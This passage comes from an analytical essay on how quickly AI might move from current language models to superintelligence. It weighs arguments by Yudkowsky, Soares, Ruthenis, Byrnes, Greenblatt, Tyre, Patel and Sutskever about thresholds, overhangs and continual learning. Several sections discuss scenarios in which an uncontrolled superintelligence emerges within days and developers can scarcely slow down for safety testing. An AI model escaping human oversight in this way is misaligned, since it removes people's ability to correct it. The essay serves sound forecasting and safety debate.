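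Yudkowsky and Soares now concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some of both from the start. They are right to concede this, and it considerably weakens the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. That comparison shows that a modest change in a mind can eventually have enormous consequences, but not how soon they would follow in a machine that has already read most of what people have written.

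### Ruthenis's all-or-nothing version

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), thinks those stored human writings would make the jump larger. His 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues much more fully for a threshold, although he says he doesn't speak for Yudkowsky or Soares.

Ruthenis thinks a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. He compares it with Turing-completeness, a property of computers. Given enough time and memory, a Turing-complete machine can run any program that any other computer can run, while a machine that falls just short can't, however fast it is. He thinks human minds are similarly universal. We can invent a new concept, such as a market, reason with it without following every trader, and then build further concepts on it. A mind that can keep doing this can enter any field, limited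 only by its memory and speed.

He thinks language models lack this ability, despite appearances. If you tell one that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. It can do this because it already has the idea of a variable and only has to apply it to a new name. Ruthenis believes language models do everything this way, using a vast stock of existing methods that covers almost any question, and that they can't make new ones.

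Crossing the threshold needn't make an AI powerful at once. The general part might at first have little computing power, or older parts of the system might usually override it. Ruthenis calls such a system a weak AGI and doubts that anyone would recognise it, since the older parts would still produce most of its behaviour.

But he thinks this stage could be very short because of an overhang, meaning existing resources that a new method could use at once. Companies already train language models with far more computing power than he thinks a minimal AGI would need. If someone found the missing method and trained a system at that scale, the system might go from weakly general to superintelligent within a few steps of a single training run.

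In later replies to critics, Ruthenis applied the same reasoning to culture. He accepted that this part of the human jump wouldn't recur, because companies already feed AI human knowledge and it wouldn't have to build up a culture slowly. In his view, AI still lacks the right architecture, and an AI that had it could skip the centuries people needed to accumulate that knowledge, which would make the jump sharper.

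This is the strongest link between the missing-ingredient premise and a sudden takeoff. It implies that the more companies invest in language models without finding the ingredient, the further AI will jump when someone does. But it assumes that the new system could make good use of existing text and computers almost immediately. A new kind of learner might need years of engineering before it could absorb human knowledge as well as language models do.

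### AGI as an invention

Defenders of the sharp left turn also have a simpler argument that doesn't need a theory of intelligence. AGI is an invention, and an invention goes from not working to working at some moment. General intelligence would be unusually powerful because it applies to so many problems. Together these claims suggest a large and sudden change, like the arrival of nuclear weapons, which could do something no earlier weapon could.

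The argument helps clarify where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. Both can accept that inventions start working at particular times. They may disagree about whether researchers still have to invent AGI or have already made the invention and only need to improve it. Anyone who accepts the missing-ingredient premise has to say that at least part of the invention lies ahead.

That still doesn't make takeoff sudden, because an invention can work and still be worse than what people already use. Nuclear weapons are a special case because a chain reaction has a physical threshold, so even the first bombs were devastating. You need some other reason to think AGI would be equally powerful from the start, such as Ruthenis's overhang.

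### Crossing the line without a jump

One of Ruthenis's critics, replying to his essay, agreed that universality is all-or-nothing but didn't expect a jump when AI reached it. Quantities such as the complexity and generality of the methods a system has learned could rise smoothly, and the system would become universal when they passed some level. Whether its abilities then jumped would depend on what universality let it do.

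Ruthenis replied that crossing the threshold does make an important difference. Before it, he argued, a system can adapt to a new field only with outside correction, such as experiments or further training. Afterwards it can build one new concept on another and learn from its own thinking. He admitted that this would beat ordinary research only if existing data already contained the answers to many unsolved problems. He thinks existing data often does contain such answers, and pointed to AI programs that predict protein folding better than any method devised by hand.

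The critic accepted that this could create a new feedback loop, but AI development already has others, such as better AI helping researchers build better AI. Ruthenis would have to show that the new loop is much stronger than these, and he hasn't. His protein example also partly weakens his argument, because those programs are narrow. If a narrow system can find answers hidden in existing data, some of the gains he expects from general intelligence will arrive before it.

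Another reader pointed out that even some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete. If cognition is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the 1990s, and improved only in speed, memory and skill since then. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence requires both a universal component and the right kind of representations to work on. If so, the comparison with Turing-completeness gives little reason to expect a sharp threshold.

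Yudkowsky has rejected a simple version of the threshold. In 2013 he called the argument for a one-time threshold of generality "much weaker" than the argument from communication. He noted that some people probably can't understand linear algebra, even though they could in principle follow written instructions for simulating someone who does. He thought a fully general mind would quickly give itself suitable ways of thinking about almost any solvable problem, and that humans fall short of this. Ruthenis counts nearly all humans as general, while Yudkowsky says only that we are much more general than chimpanzees. Ruthenis considers this mostly a difference of wording, but it affects the forecast, because if generality has many degrees, an AI could move through them one at a time.

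Other critics deny that there is a single ability to gain. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, questions whether even humans are truly general. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts systems with superhuman ability in some fields and surprising failures in others, which is a good description of AI in 2026. But a sharp jump doesn't require perfect generality. As the reference article on Yudkowsky's concept points out, people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, yet they still learn vastly more kinds of things than chimpanzees do.

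### What it predicts

A forecast of smooth progress followed by a jump is hard to test, because years of smooth progress fit gradualism equally well. In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that nothing much came to mind, and that he usually couldn't predict such things from his model.

Ngo did get one useful prediction from Yudkowsky. Ngo argued that narrow AI would probably become better at scientific research than the least intellectually able people before AGI arrived. Those people are generally intelligent too, and their brains are very similar to Einstein's, so it would be odd if AI without general intelligence stalled in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that such AI would stall below even the least able people. He also thought it would be "quite weird"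 to spend a long time with AI that could hold humanlike conversations and run companies but wasn't much good at science.

At least in mathematics, language models are now far above the bottom of the human range, as Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. If language models lack general intelligence, Yudkowsky's guess about their limits was wrong, and if they have it, AI crossed the threshold without the sharp left turn that Soares described. Defenders could reply that AI has only just crossed the threshold and the jump is under way, since hardly anyone expected that proof so soon. But crossing a general threshold should have improved other abilities too, and household robots haven't had a year of comparable progress.

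Ruthenis gave a different answer before the proof. In *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (October 2025), he wrote that language models could basically automate formal mathematics without becoming AGI. They can recall far more theorems than a person and consider more of them at once, so they can solve problems for which a human would need a new idea. This was a good prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, which called the idea of an AI that is superhuman only in a field like mathematics incoherent. The newer view may be right, but it means that even an impressive proof can no longer count as evidence that language models have become general.

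He gave a 5% chance that leading language models were already generally intelligent and a 10% chance that they would become so, which he expected to be a discontinuity. He gave another 5% to models that could automate their own improvement without becoming general, and 80% to models that could do neither or would reach a disappointing end. A month earlier, in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, he had said he was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI. He thought it implausible that a better paradigm would take as long as ten years to arrive.

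Ruthenis also suggested watching how language models handle simple trick riddles. Each new model of the time still fell for some, even when it had time to check its answers. If this whole class of mistakes suddenly disappears, he would expect something to have changed in how the models work internally. Researchers can look for such a sudden change, although a gradual decline in these mistakes would be hard to interpret.

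Soares acknowledged in 2022 that people who doubt his model will probably keep doubting it until it's too late, because he had already seen most of the evidence he expected to give advance warning. A technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, could change his mind. He didn't say which thresholds, only that he hoped he would recognise them.

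A better test would come if a company gave AI one of the missing abilities, such as continual learning. If the threshold view is right and that was the last ability missing, the new system should improve abruptly in many unrelated fields, including some in which it had no training. If it became an excellent office worker but was still very bad at kitchen work, that would be only modest evidence against the theory, because its defenders could say that another ability was still missing. Abrupt improvement in every field would be much stronger evidence for the theory, but by then there might be little time left to act on it.

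## Byrnes: a compact learning algorithm that quickly becomes superintelligent

Like Ruthenis, Steven Byrnes thinks language models lack a way of learning that would take AI straight past human ability. He also thinks researchers already have a working example to study, the human brain. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for AI going rapidly from unimpressive to superintelligent), he forecasts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever companies add to them. He expects somebody to eventually discover a fairly simple learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, that will become superintelligent.

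Byrnes illustrates the claim about language models but says he won't argue for it. Groups of people have founded companies and grown them to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help, while language models need people to assign tasks and keep the project on track. He compares this to humans being able to run a business only if angels stepped in every so often.

### One design for farming and rockets

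Byrnes bases his argument mostly on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which learns from scratch. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which has only about 25,000 genes and has to specify the rest of the body too.

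Humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets with one brain design, which has hardly changed since our ancestors lived on the savannah. Someone remotely controlling an unfamiliar robot gets better with a few hours of practice, without anyone having to redesign their brain.

Byrnes expects AI to work the same way. He thinks nobody will have to adapt it to each new job, whereas many economists assume that people will have to and many AI researchers assume that AI will do it. To get a language model to run a restaurant, he says, its developers would probably collect emails and files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, which is not how any human owner learned.

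The brain proves that a general learner is possible and that its design is fairly compact. It is much weaker evidence about how long people will take to find that design, since compact designs can be very hard to discover. Byrnes admits that it's rare for a hugely profitable technology to appear suddenly when someone could have invented it years before. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

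He also used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved despite a $1 million prize, as an example of a very hard problem that could still have an elegant answer. Seventeen months later, a mathematician and a language model proved it. That supports his point that a problem can go unsolved for generations and then be solved sooner than forecasters expect, but it is also some evidence against his low opinion of language models.

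Some readers doubted that the missing ingredient is in the cortex. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what language models already do and that the missing ingredient is elsewhere. Another quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If they're right, developers may be able to add the missing ingredient to a language model, and Byrnes's argument for a separate, sudden paradigm becomes much weaker.

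### When his clock starts

Byrnes expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the new paradigm's first impressive result and superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he thinks the same step takes in AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

He expects the gap to last between zero and two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run could produce the first impressive system and the first superintelligence in the same week. He thinks training a system from scratch to adult human level might take a couple of weeks, because computers can run the learning process much faster than a brain and in many copies at once. In 2025 he guessed that the new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but stressed that nobody knows.

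Byrnes counts a result as impressive if it clearly points towards AGI. Examples include useful help with AI research, a huge new commercial opportunity, or just being visibly intelligent. He starts timing the transition at the first such result, and expects most of the work to happen before then. He allows that an early version might already be making money in robotics while hardly anyone sees it as a path to AGI.

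This makes his forecast easier to reconcile with LeCun's. LeCun expects years of systems at about the level of a cat. Byrnes could see those same systems and say that the paradigm still hadn't done anything impressive, though he and LeCun disagree about what would happen next.

The superintelligence Byrnes has in mind would learn very quickly, but it wouldn't know everything. He compares it to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that can share their thoughts directly. If their training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, they might not be able to answer a question about it. But after a day of reading and experimenting, which would feel to them like months or years, they would understand it better than any human expert.

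### Why it wouldn't stop at human level

Language models became useful early because they copy people. Byrnes thinks this imitation learning quickly makes a system very capable but has a natural limit, because it's unclear how copying existing human knowledge would take AI far beyond it.

Byrnes doesn't think brains learn by copying in this sense. If you hear a sentence you don't understand, you usually ask what it means rather than start repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would ever do this.

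A system that learned like a brain would therefore have to learn everything from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to play like a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better than any human. He expects general intelligence to follow the same pattern. Every obstacle he can imagine between the new paradigm and superintelligence would also stop a system from using language or doing intellectual work that language models can't. So once a system could do those things, those obstacles would already be gone.

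Developers could also improve it in obvious ways, by giving it more artificial neurons, running it faster, making it more curious, or copying it and combining what the copies had learned.

This is the most important step in Byrnes's argument, and I think only half of it works. There is no special reason for a system that doesn't copy people to stop improving at human level. But it could improve without a pause and still take ten years to go from the level of a weak student to that of the best scientist alive.

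Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made a version of this objection in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He pointed out that AI took many years to get through the human range in chess and Go. Even AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that also learned from scratch, needed a fair amount of extra computing power to do so. He measures ability in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of people.

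He estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised the program's ability by 2 to 4 standard deviations. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the middle of the range, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects general AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

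If a new paradigm improved tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, the Go-like climb would take one and a half to two and a half years, and the slower one four or five. These figures are very rough, and a new paradigm might have plenty of spare computers to use from the start. Still, on these figures, AlphaZero's example fits Byrnes's two years only if general intelligence is about as easy to improve as Go.

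Learning a real-world field may well be harder than learning Go. Another reader noted that a Go program can play any number of games, always gets a clear result, and loses nothing when it fails. An AI learning biology or business would often have to wait for expensive experiments.

### Little warning, even without self-improvement

In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to fall sharply when the paradigm changes. People who expect language models to take off quickly usually assume that each improvement will be harder to find, but that AI systems will increase the effort by even more. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on this extra effort, because he thinks little work will be left after the change.

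AI systems might still improve themselves, shortening an already short period, but Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much emphasis on this. In his view, an AI that was excellent at AI research would owe that skill to a general ability that made it excellent at everything else too, so the decisive change would already have happened by then.

Byrnes expects little or no deployment before superintelligence. Two years beforehand, the new systems would still be less useful than today's language models. An engineer who could prepare one for customers would do better to spend the time improving it. He also thinks the systems would need so little computing power that their developers wouldn't have to earn money quickly to pay for more. The world economy would therefore skip the four-year doubling that comes before the final jump in Christiano's slow takeoff.

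In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes explained why outsiders might miss signs of the next paradigm. He compared language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. A heat tile for a spacecraft doesn't improve an aeroplane, so people who care only about aeroplanes will ignore it. Companies may likewise ignore an important part of the next paradigm because it doesn't improve language models.

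This is plausible for individual ideas, but the search for a new paradigm has become much more visible since he wrote the essay. LeCun's and Silver's investors will presumably want to see results along the way. The crucial algorithm could still come from somebody else, but a promising early result would now attract attention and money much faster than in 2025.

Byrnes also doubts that developers could choose to slow down for long. To do so, one group would need to have a large lead and keep its algorithm secret while it ran safety tests. He thinks this might realistically gain a few months.

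### What Greenblatt thinks would come first

Greenblatt expects a weaker version of any new paradigm to come before the complete one. He says that language models also have a simple core, and that a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work, but researchers still took many years to get from that core to today's systems. He also thinks the parts of the brain that matter for intelligence are probably much more complex than a language model's learning algorithm.

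He thinks developers would combine the weaker version with what they already have. Almost any paradigm can use some imitation, so a brain-like system could learn from enormous amounts of human text. The combined system might be worse than a pure brain-like system in the long run, but it would be useful sooner and at a lower level of ability. AI would then pass through the human range more slowly.

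Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone installs a module in Alice's brain that makes her automatically say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. Byrnes thinks this would get in the way of her understanding, although being able to predict what Bob would say would help her. He expects that a mixture of imitation and brain-like learning would be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

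He added that if the mixture was no better than a language model, his forecast would be "off the hook", since the two years start only when the new paradigm does impressive things that language models can't. That's consistent, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because mediocre early systems can't refute it.

Greenblatt answered that Alice's case doesn't settle much. Developers only have to find some way of using human data, which needn't involve making the brain's own algorithm copy people, and they would have strong commercial reasons to look for one. I find this more convincing than the thought experiment because Alice has one brain and can't turn the module off when it's unhelpful, whereas engineers can try hundreds of combinations and keep whichever works best.

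Another commenter asked why most of the work should come before the first impressive result. The brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each of which was probably useful when it appeared, since evolution improves things step by step. Researchers might build a basic AGI with a few of these innovations and then spend years finding the rest.

Another reader replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Inventors developed it gradually from cruder machines, but if you copied a modern one part by part, it might not run until you added the last piece. Byrnes himself answered that the other useful parts of the brain are either already known to language-model researchers or wouldn't help a language model. That explains why he doesn't expect impressive hybrids, but it doesn't show that the cortex's algorithm is a single discovery.

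Greenblatt also gave probabilities for several different events:

| Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3% | A small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a better-equipped group has powerful AI and while other groups aren't deliberately holding back |
| 10% | A sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research |
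| 20% | An advance of that size happens at any point before extreme superintelligence |
| 65% | Language models are the main route to AGI, or to fully automated AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035 |
| 30% | Superintelligence comes basically from scaling language models, which he was even less sure about |

Byrnes allows up to two years and doesn't insist on such a small team, so the 3% isn't Greenblatt's probability that Byrnes is right. Greenblatt expected takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade, so their ranges overlap. They differ more about the world just before superintelligence. Greenblatt expects powerful AI to be running on huge computer clusters by then and already doing much of AI research, while Byrnes expects the new paradigm to have produced hardly anything.

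Greenblatt thought the enormous investment in AI had already provided some evidence for his view, favouring a slower takeoff by about two to one. By that estimate, someone who had been 90% sure of a sudden takeoff should still be about 82% sure.

### The search for a bottleneck

Byrnes has a good challenge for people who expect a gradual takeoff. He asks them to name a bottleneck that would let the new paradigm do impressive work but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of research. They often argue that speed, size or copying could make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so these advantages won't all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes accepts that this could be true of any one advantage, but says that something must still slow progress down for takeoff to be gradual.

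He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck after they understood the brain in outline, they could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe its details. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang".

Greenblatt answers that the first impressive version might be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would be better than them at some tasks. Researchers would then have to improve the algorithm, or companies would have to build more computers, and either could take years. This meets Byrnes's challenge, at least in principle, because such an inefficient system could be impressive without being superintelligent.

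Such a bottleneck would be short if researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after a method starts working, but it could last much longer if they need thousands of person-years to find many small improvements that multiply together. Byrnes looked at the history of language models in his 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and concluded that researchers get close quickly.

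He relied heavily on a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments on the most important innovations and found that these explained less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that other innovations explained less than another factor of ten.

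Byrnes concluded that replacing an older kind of network with the transformer made a huge difference, especially in large models. Apart from that, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably added up to less than a factor of ten. He first guessed three to five, then raised the figure after readers mentioned improvements he had missed.

One of his examples is Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly estimates that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software that makes better use of the hardware.

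Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This figure includes the later stages of training. It may conflict less with Byrnes's estimate than it seems to, because Byrnes counts better data separately, including training small models on the output of larger ones.

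Even if Byrnes's numbers are right, they don't clearly support a sudden takeoff. Small gains could mean that the transformer was already close to its limit, or that better algorithms are hard to find. If a new method started 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and improved only tenfold in eight years, it would remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time.

Byrnes admits the comparison is weak evidence. He thinks his case is stronger for a brain-like system, because it wouldn't rely on human data and would need so little computing power that it could be tested quickly. So his reply to Greenblatt depends on his estimate of how much computing power the new paradigm needs. If the first working versions need a data centre, Greenblatt's bottleneck becomes plausible again.

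### What he changed in 2026

In the interview with Shapira, Byrnes still expected the new paradigm to go from almost unknown to superintelligent within a year or two, even without AI improving itself. He also expected catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job losses, though he wouldn't tie that prediction to a particular unemployment rate.

He did change how he describes the limits of language models. He used to say they would plateau, but he now thinks "plateau" was the wrong word, because a system can keep getting better at some things without ever becoming good at others. Chess engines, for example, are still improving at chess. He also said that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what language models could do by 2026.

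His narrower claim is that language models can't keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas. He thinks a model might invent an important mathematical concept but couldn't absorb it, work with it for months and then develop a whole field from it, because the model's network stays frozen and it can keep new ideas only in its temporary working text. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and the modern economy, but he doesn't think the models would.

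The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against this claim. Byrnes had explained AI's success at Olympiad problems by saying that models had seen tens of thousands of similar ones, but that explanation is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis. Still, Alpöge's months of guidance may have supplied the long-term learning that Byrnes says the model lacks.

If a language model developed a new field on its own over several months, with each discovery building on the last, that would be much stronger evidence against Byrnes. His premise would then be wrong, or very nearly wrong. A brain-like algorithm might still exist and quickly become superintelligent once somebody found it, but the world would already have very capable AI by then.

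## A missing ability added to today's models: a jump or a continuation

Byrnes expects the new paradigm to develop separately from language models, but many others expect developers to add the missing ability to existing models. The usual candidate is continual learning, which people have used to argue for both a sudden takeoff and a gradual one. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, has made arguments of both kinds.

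### Tyre's two worlds

Yudkowsky guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence would take "zero to two" more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, thinks it matters enormously whether the number is zero.

If companies have already found every technique they need, each new model would be somewhat better than the last at working alone. Models would progress from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer, then a researcher, and eventually a once-in-a-generation researcher. The last stage might take only months or weeks, but progress would still be continuous. It would also require a huge industrial effort, which governments could see and regulate.

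If at least one breakthrough is missing, Tyre expects a much more abrupt change. Today's models already have far more knowledge than any person, can work with far more text at once and reason much faster. In this scenario, they lack something a person needs to complete an open-ended investigation. Tyre's example is a kind of continual learning that lets an AI reorganise its concepts as it works. With the missing ability added, the first AGI would have all the other advantages from the start. It could be as crude as GPT-2 by the standards of its own paradigm and still be the most capable being on Earth. Tyre thinks the world could go from useful but narrow AI tools to an uncontrolled superintelligence within hours or days.

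Like Ruthenis, Tyre describes an overhang, but he emphasizes the skills that language models already have. The jump he describes therefore depends on the new part fitting into an existing model. A brain-like system that had to learn everything from scratch might think quickly, but it wouldn't start out knowing medicine or law. Byrnes doubts that anyone can usefully combine brain-like AI with language models, while Greenblatt expects developers to find a way.

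The combination would also have to work well almost immediately. Tyre concedes that the first version might not be very good, but expects developers to scale it up as soon as it does something older models couldn't.

One reader thought the result would be more gradual, because inventors usually produce a bad version first and then a slightly better one. The reader's example was reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These were arguably the biggest publicly known advance of the previous eighteen months, yet OpenAI had a prototype in November 2023, long before it released its first reasoning model, o1. The reader gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough lasting roughly a month would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. They gave about a 40% chance to a milder version, in which very powerful AI appears while a method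 less than a year old is temporarily making progress much faster.

### Learning every job at once

Patel came to continual learning through his own failures with language models. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do small jobs for his show, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, and it never improved. A model might pick up his taste four paragraphs into an essay he was writing with it, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

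Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped that day, this weakness would have kept the loss of white-collar jobs below 25%. But he also expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models once someone solved the problem, because copies of an AI can pool what they learn. One copy could learn accounting while another learned to run a warehouse, and the developer could merge both sets of lessons into the model that every copy uses. Patel thought such an AI might in effect become superintelligent "quite rapidly", even if nobody improved its algorithm further.

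Pooling could be very powerful. As a rough example, suppose a company has 10,000 copies, each working 40 hours a week. Together they get 400,000 hours of experience a week, or about 200 years of full-time work. Even if merging lost 99% of it, the model would gain about two years of experience every week.

Much of that experience would be repetitive, though. The first thousand copies working as consultants might each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely face a problem that no other copy had faced.

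Nobody knows how well merging would work either. A network that learns something new tends to lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He considers the problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Even if he is right, combining the experience of 10,000 copies is probably harder than keeping one network's old skills intact. Greenblatt added, in a comment on Patel's essay, that the rise to superintelligence might be slower if learning from few examples took a lot of computing power.

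Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, an AI video editor would understand his channel as well after six months as a human editor would. Because companies have good reasons to release new features early, he predicted "a broken early version" first and plenty of warning before a fully working one. So even in June, Patel expected the ability itself to arrive gradually, but he expected a jump in the models' value once they had it.

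### Sutskever's eager student

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to work on a similar kind of learner. He described it in Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*.

Sutskever thinks the basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students who both become very good at programming contests. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and he compares today's models to the first. People learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution can hardly have prepared us for either, so he suspects humans have a better general method of learning.

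He said he had opinions about what that method is but couldn't discuss them freely. He did talk about value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately that a turn went badly, whereas a model trained in the simplest way learns nothing until it finishes the whole task. But he thought value functions would mainly make training more efficient, so they probably aren't all that's missing. It's also unclear whether his method would extend a language model or replace it.

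Sutskever imagines the result as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows rather little but is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would count as superintelligent even before it had learned a job, because it could learn any of them. Asked when a system would learn as well as a person and become superhuman as a result, he said in 5 to 20 years, which means between 2030 and 2045. But he didn't say how long the step from human-like learning to superhuman ability would take.

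SSI originally planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker products along the way. Sutskever said that even under that plan it would release the system gradually, and that he had come to care more about releasing AI in stages because people find powerful AI so hard to imagine until they see it. A company can still release a system slowly after a very sudden breakthrough, and the first public version might already learn faster than any human. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but wouldn't say how rapid. Such an AI would be an extremely efficient worker, but the slower pace of much of the world could limit its effect.

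Patel asked why the first company with such a learner wouldn't take everything, since it could put a copy into every job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but had a strong intuition that things would go differently. He expects several companies to build such systems at roughly the same time and then specialise. One might be excellent at litigation, and its rivals wouldn't want to spend a fortune learning what it already knew. This reply is weak, because the ability to learn any job quickly, which would make such an AI so valuable, should also make it cheap to enter a new field.

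Sutskever also said in the interview that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified that he thinks scaling will keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes a Tyre-style jump somewhat more likely if developers can add what is missing to existing models, because the longer those models improve, the more abilities the new learner would start with.

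Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had raised $7 billion and might soon show its first product. If that product is a language model, Sutskever's new approach may have more in common with the current one than he suggested.

### What Patel changed his mind about

A week after the Sutskever interview came out, Patel published a second essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. It offers much more support for a gradual transition than his June essay, but he doesn't announce a change of mind and keeps much of what he said earlier. He still expects AGI to mean billions of human-like minds that can merge what they learn, and he still thinks learning on the job will be the main source of improvement after that. The essay's subtitle describes him as "explosively bullish in the long term".

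Patel changed his view of how the problem would be solved. In June he described continual learning as one big bottleneck, with a discontinuity once it was solved. In December he compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be very powerful, but it didn't solve the problem completely, and models have been getting better at it ever since. Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought it might take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level.

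He also stopped treating continual learning as the last big obstacle. He predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on it and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that AGI would still need several other things. If he's right, solving continual learning would expose another limit, and the jump he described in June would be smaller.

Patel concluded that the first company to make progress wouldn't dominate the market. He agreed that the contest would be over if a complete solution appeared suddenly, but he expected an early, limited version, and thought rivals could work out how it was built by using it. Sutskever was less sure they could. He thought rivals would learn only that something different was possible, and would then have to find out how it worked.

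Patel's evidence is that earlier advantages of this kind didn't last. Competition became fiercer, even though people expected data from users, and later data generated by the models themselves, to put the leading company further ahead. Continual learning could be different, because a rival that copies the method doesn't get the experience, which could amount to thousands of years of work. So Patel's conclusion depends on the early versions learning so little, for long enough, that the leader can't build up much of a lead.

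One reader of Byrnes's essay also expected memory and continual learning to work badly at first and gradually improve. They still thought takeoff would probably be faster under a new paradigm than with language models, and expected a jump in the systems' usefulness.

### A matter of degree

Companies already teach their models new things, but mostly between releases. An AI 2027 co-author, commenting on Patel's June essay, described how that interval might shrink. A developer would give the model extra training every week, and later every day, using more and more data from its actual work. In the AI 2027 scenario, a clumsy version of this in early 2027 is replaced by something more elegant by the middle of that year. The co-author gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did, mainly because he expected AI programmers to speed up the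 research.

Greenblatt thinks people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which isn't so different from reinforcement learning. Current AI is worse than people at judging its own work reliably, and it learns less from each attempt. He sees these as differences of degree and says AI is improving on both. If he's right, there may be no single discovery that gives AI continual learning.

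That doesn't quite settle the argument with Tyre, because a system's weakest ability can improve slowly while the system as a whole changes fast. An AI that learned from experience a tenth as efficiently as a person could still become superhuman overall by using a thousand copies, perfect recall and much greater speed. Greenblatt himself expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans.

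Reasoning is probably the best precedent, since developers added that supposedly missing ability to existing models too. They did this largely through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems that software could check. As Patel points out, the idea sounds simple, but OpenAI still took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. Other companies then caught up quickly. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for building a comparable model four months later.

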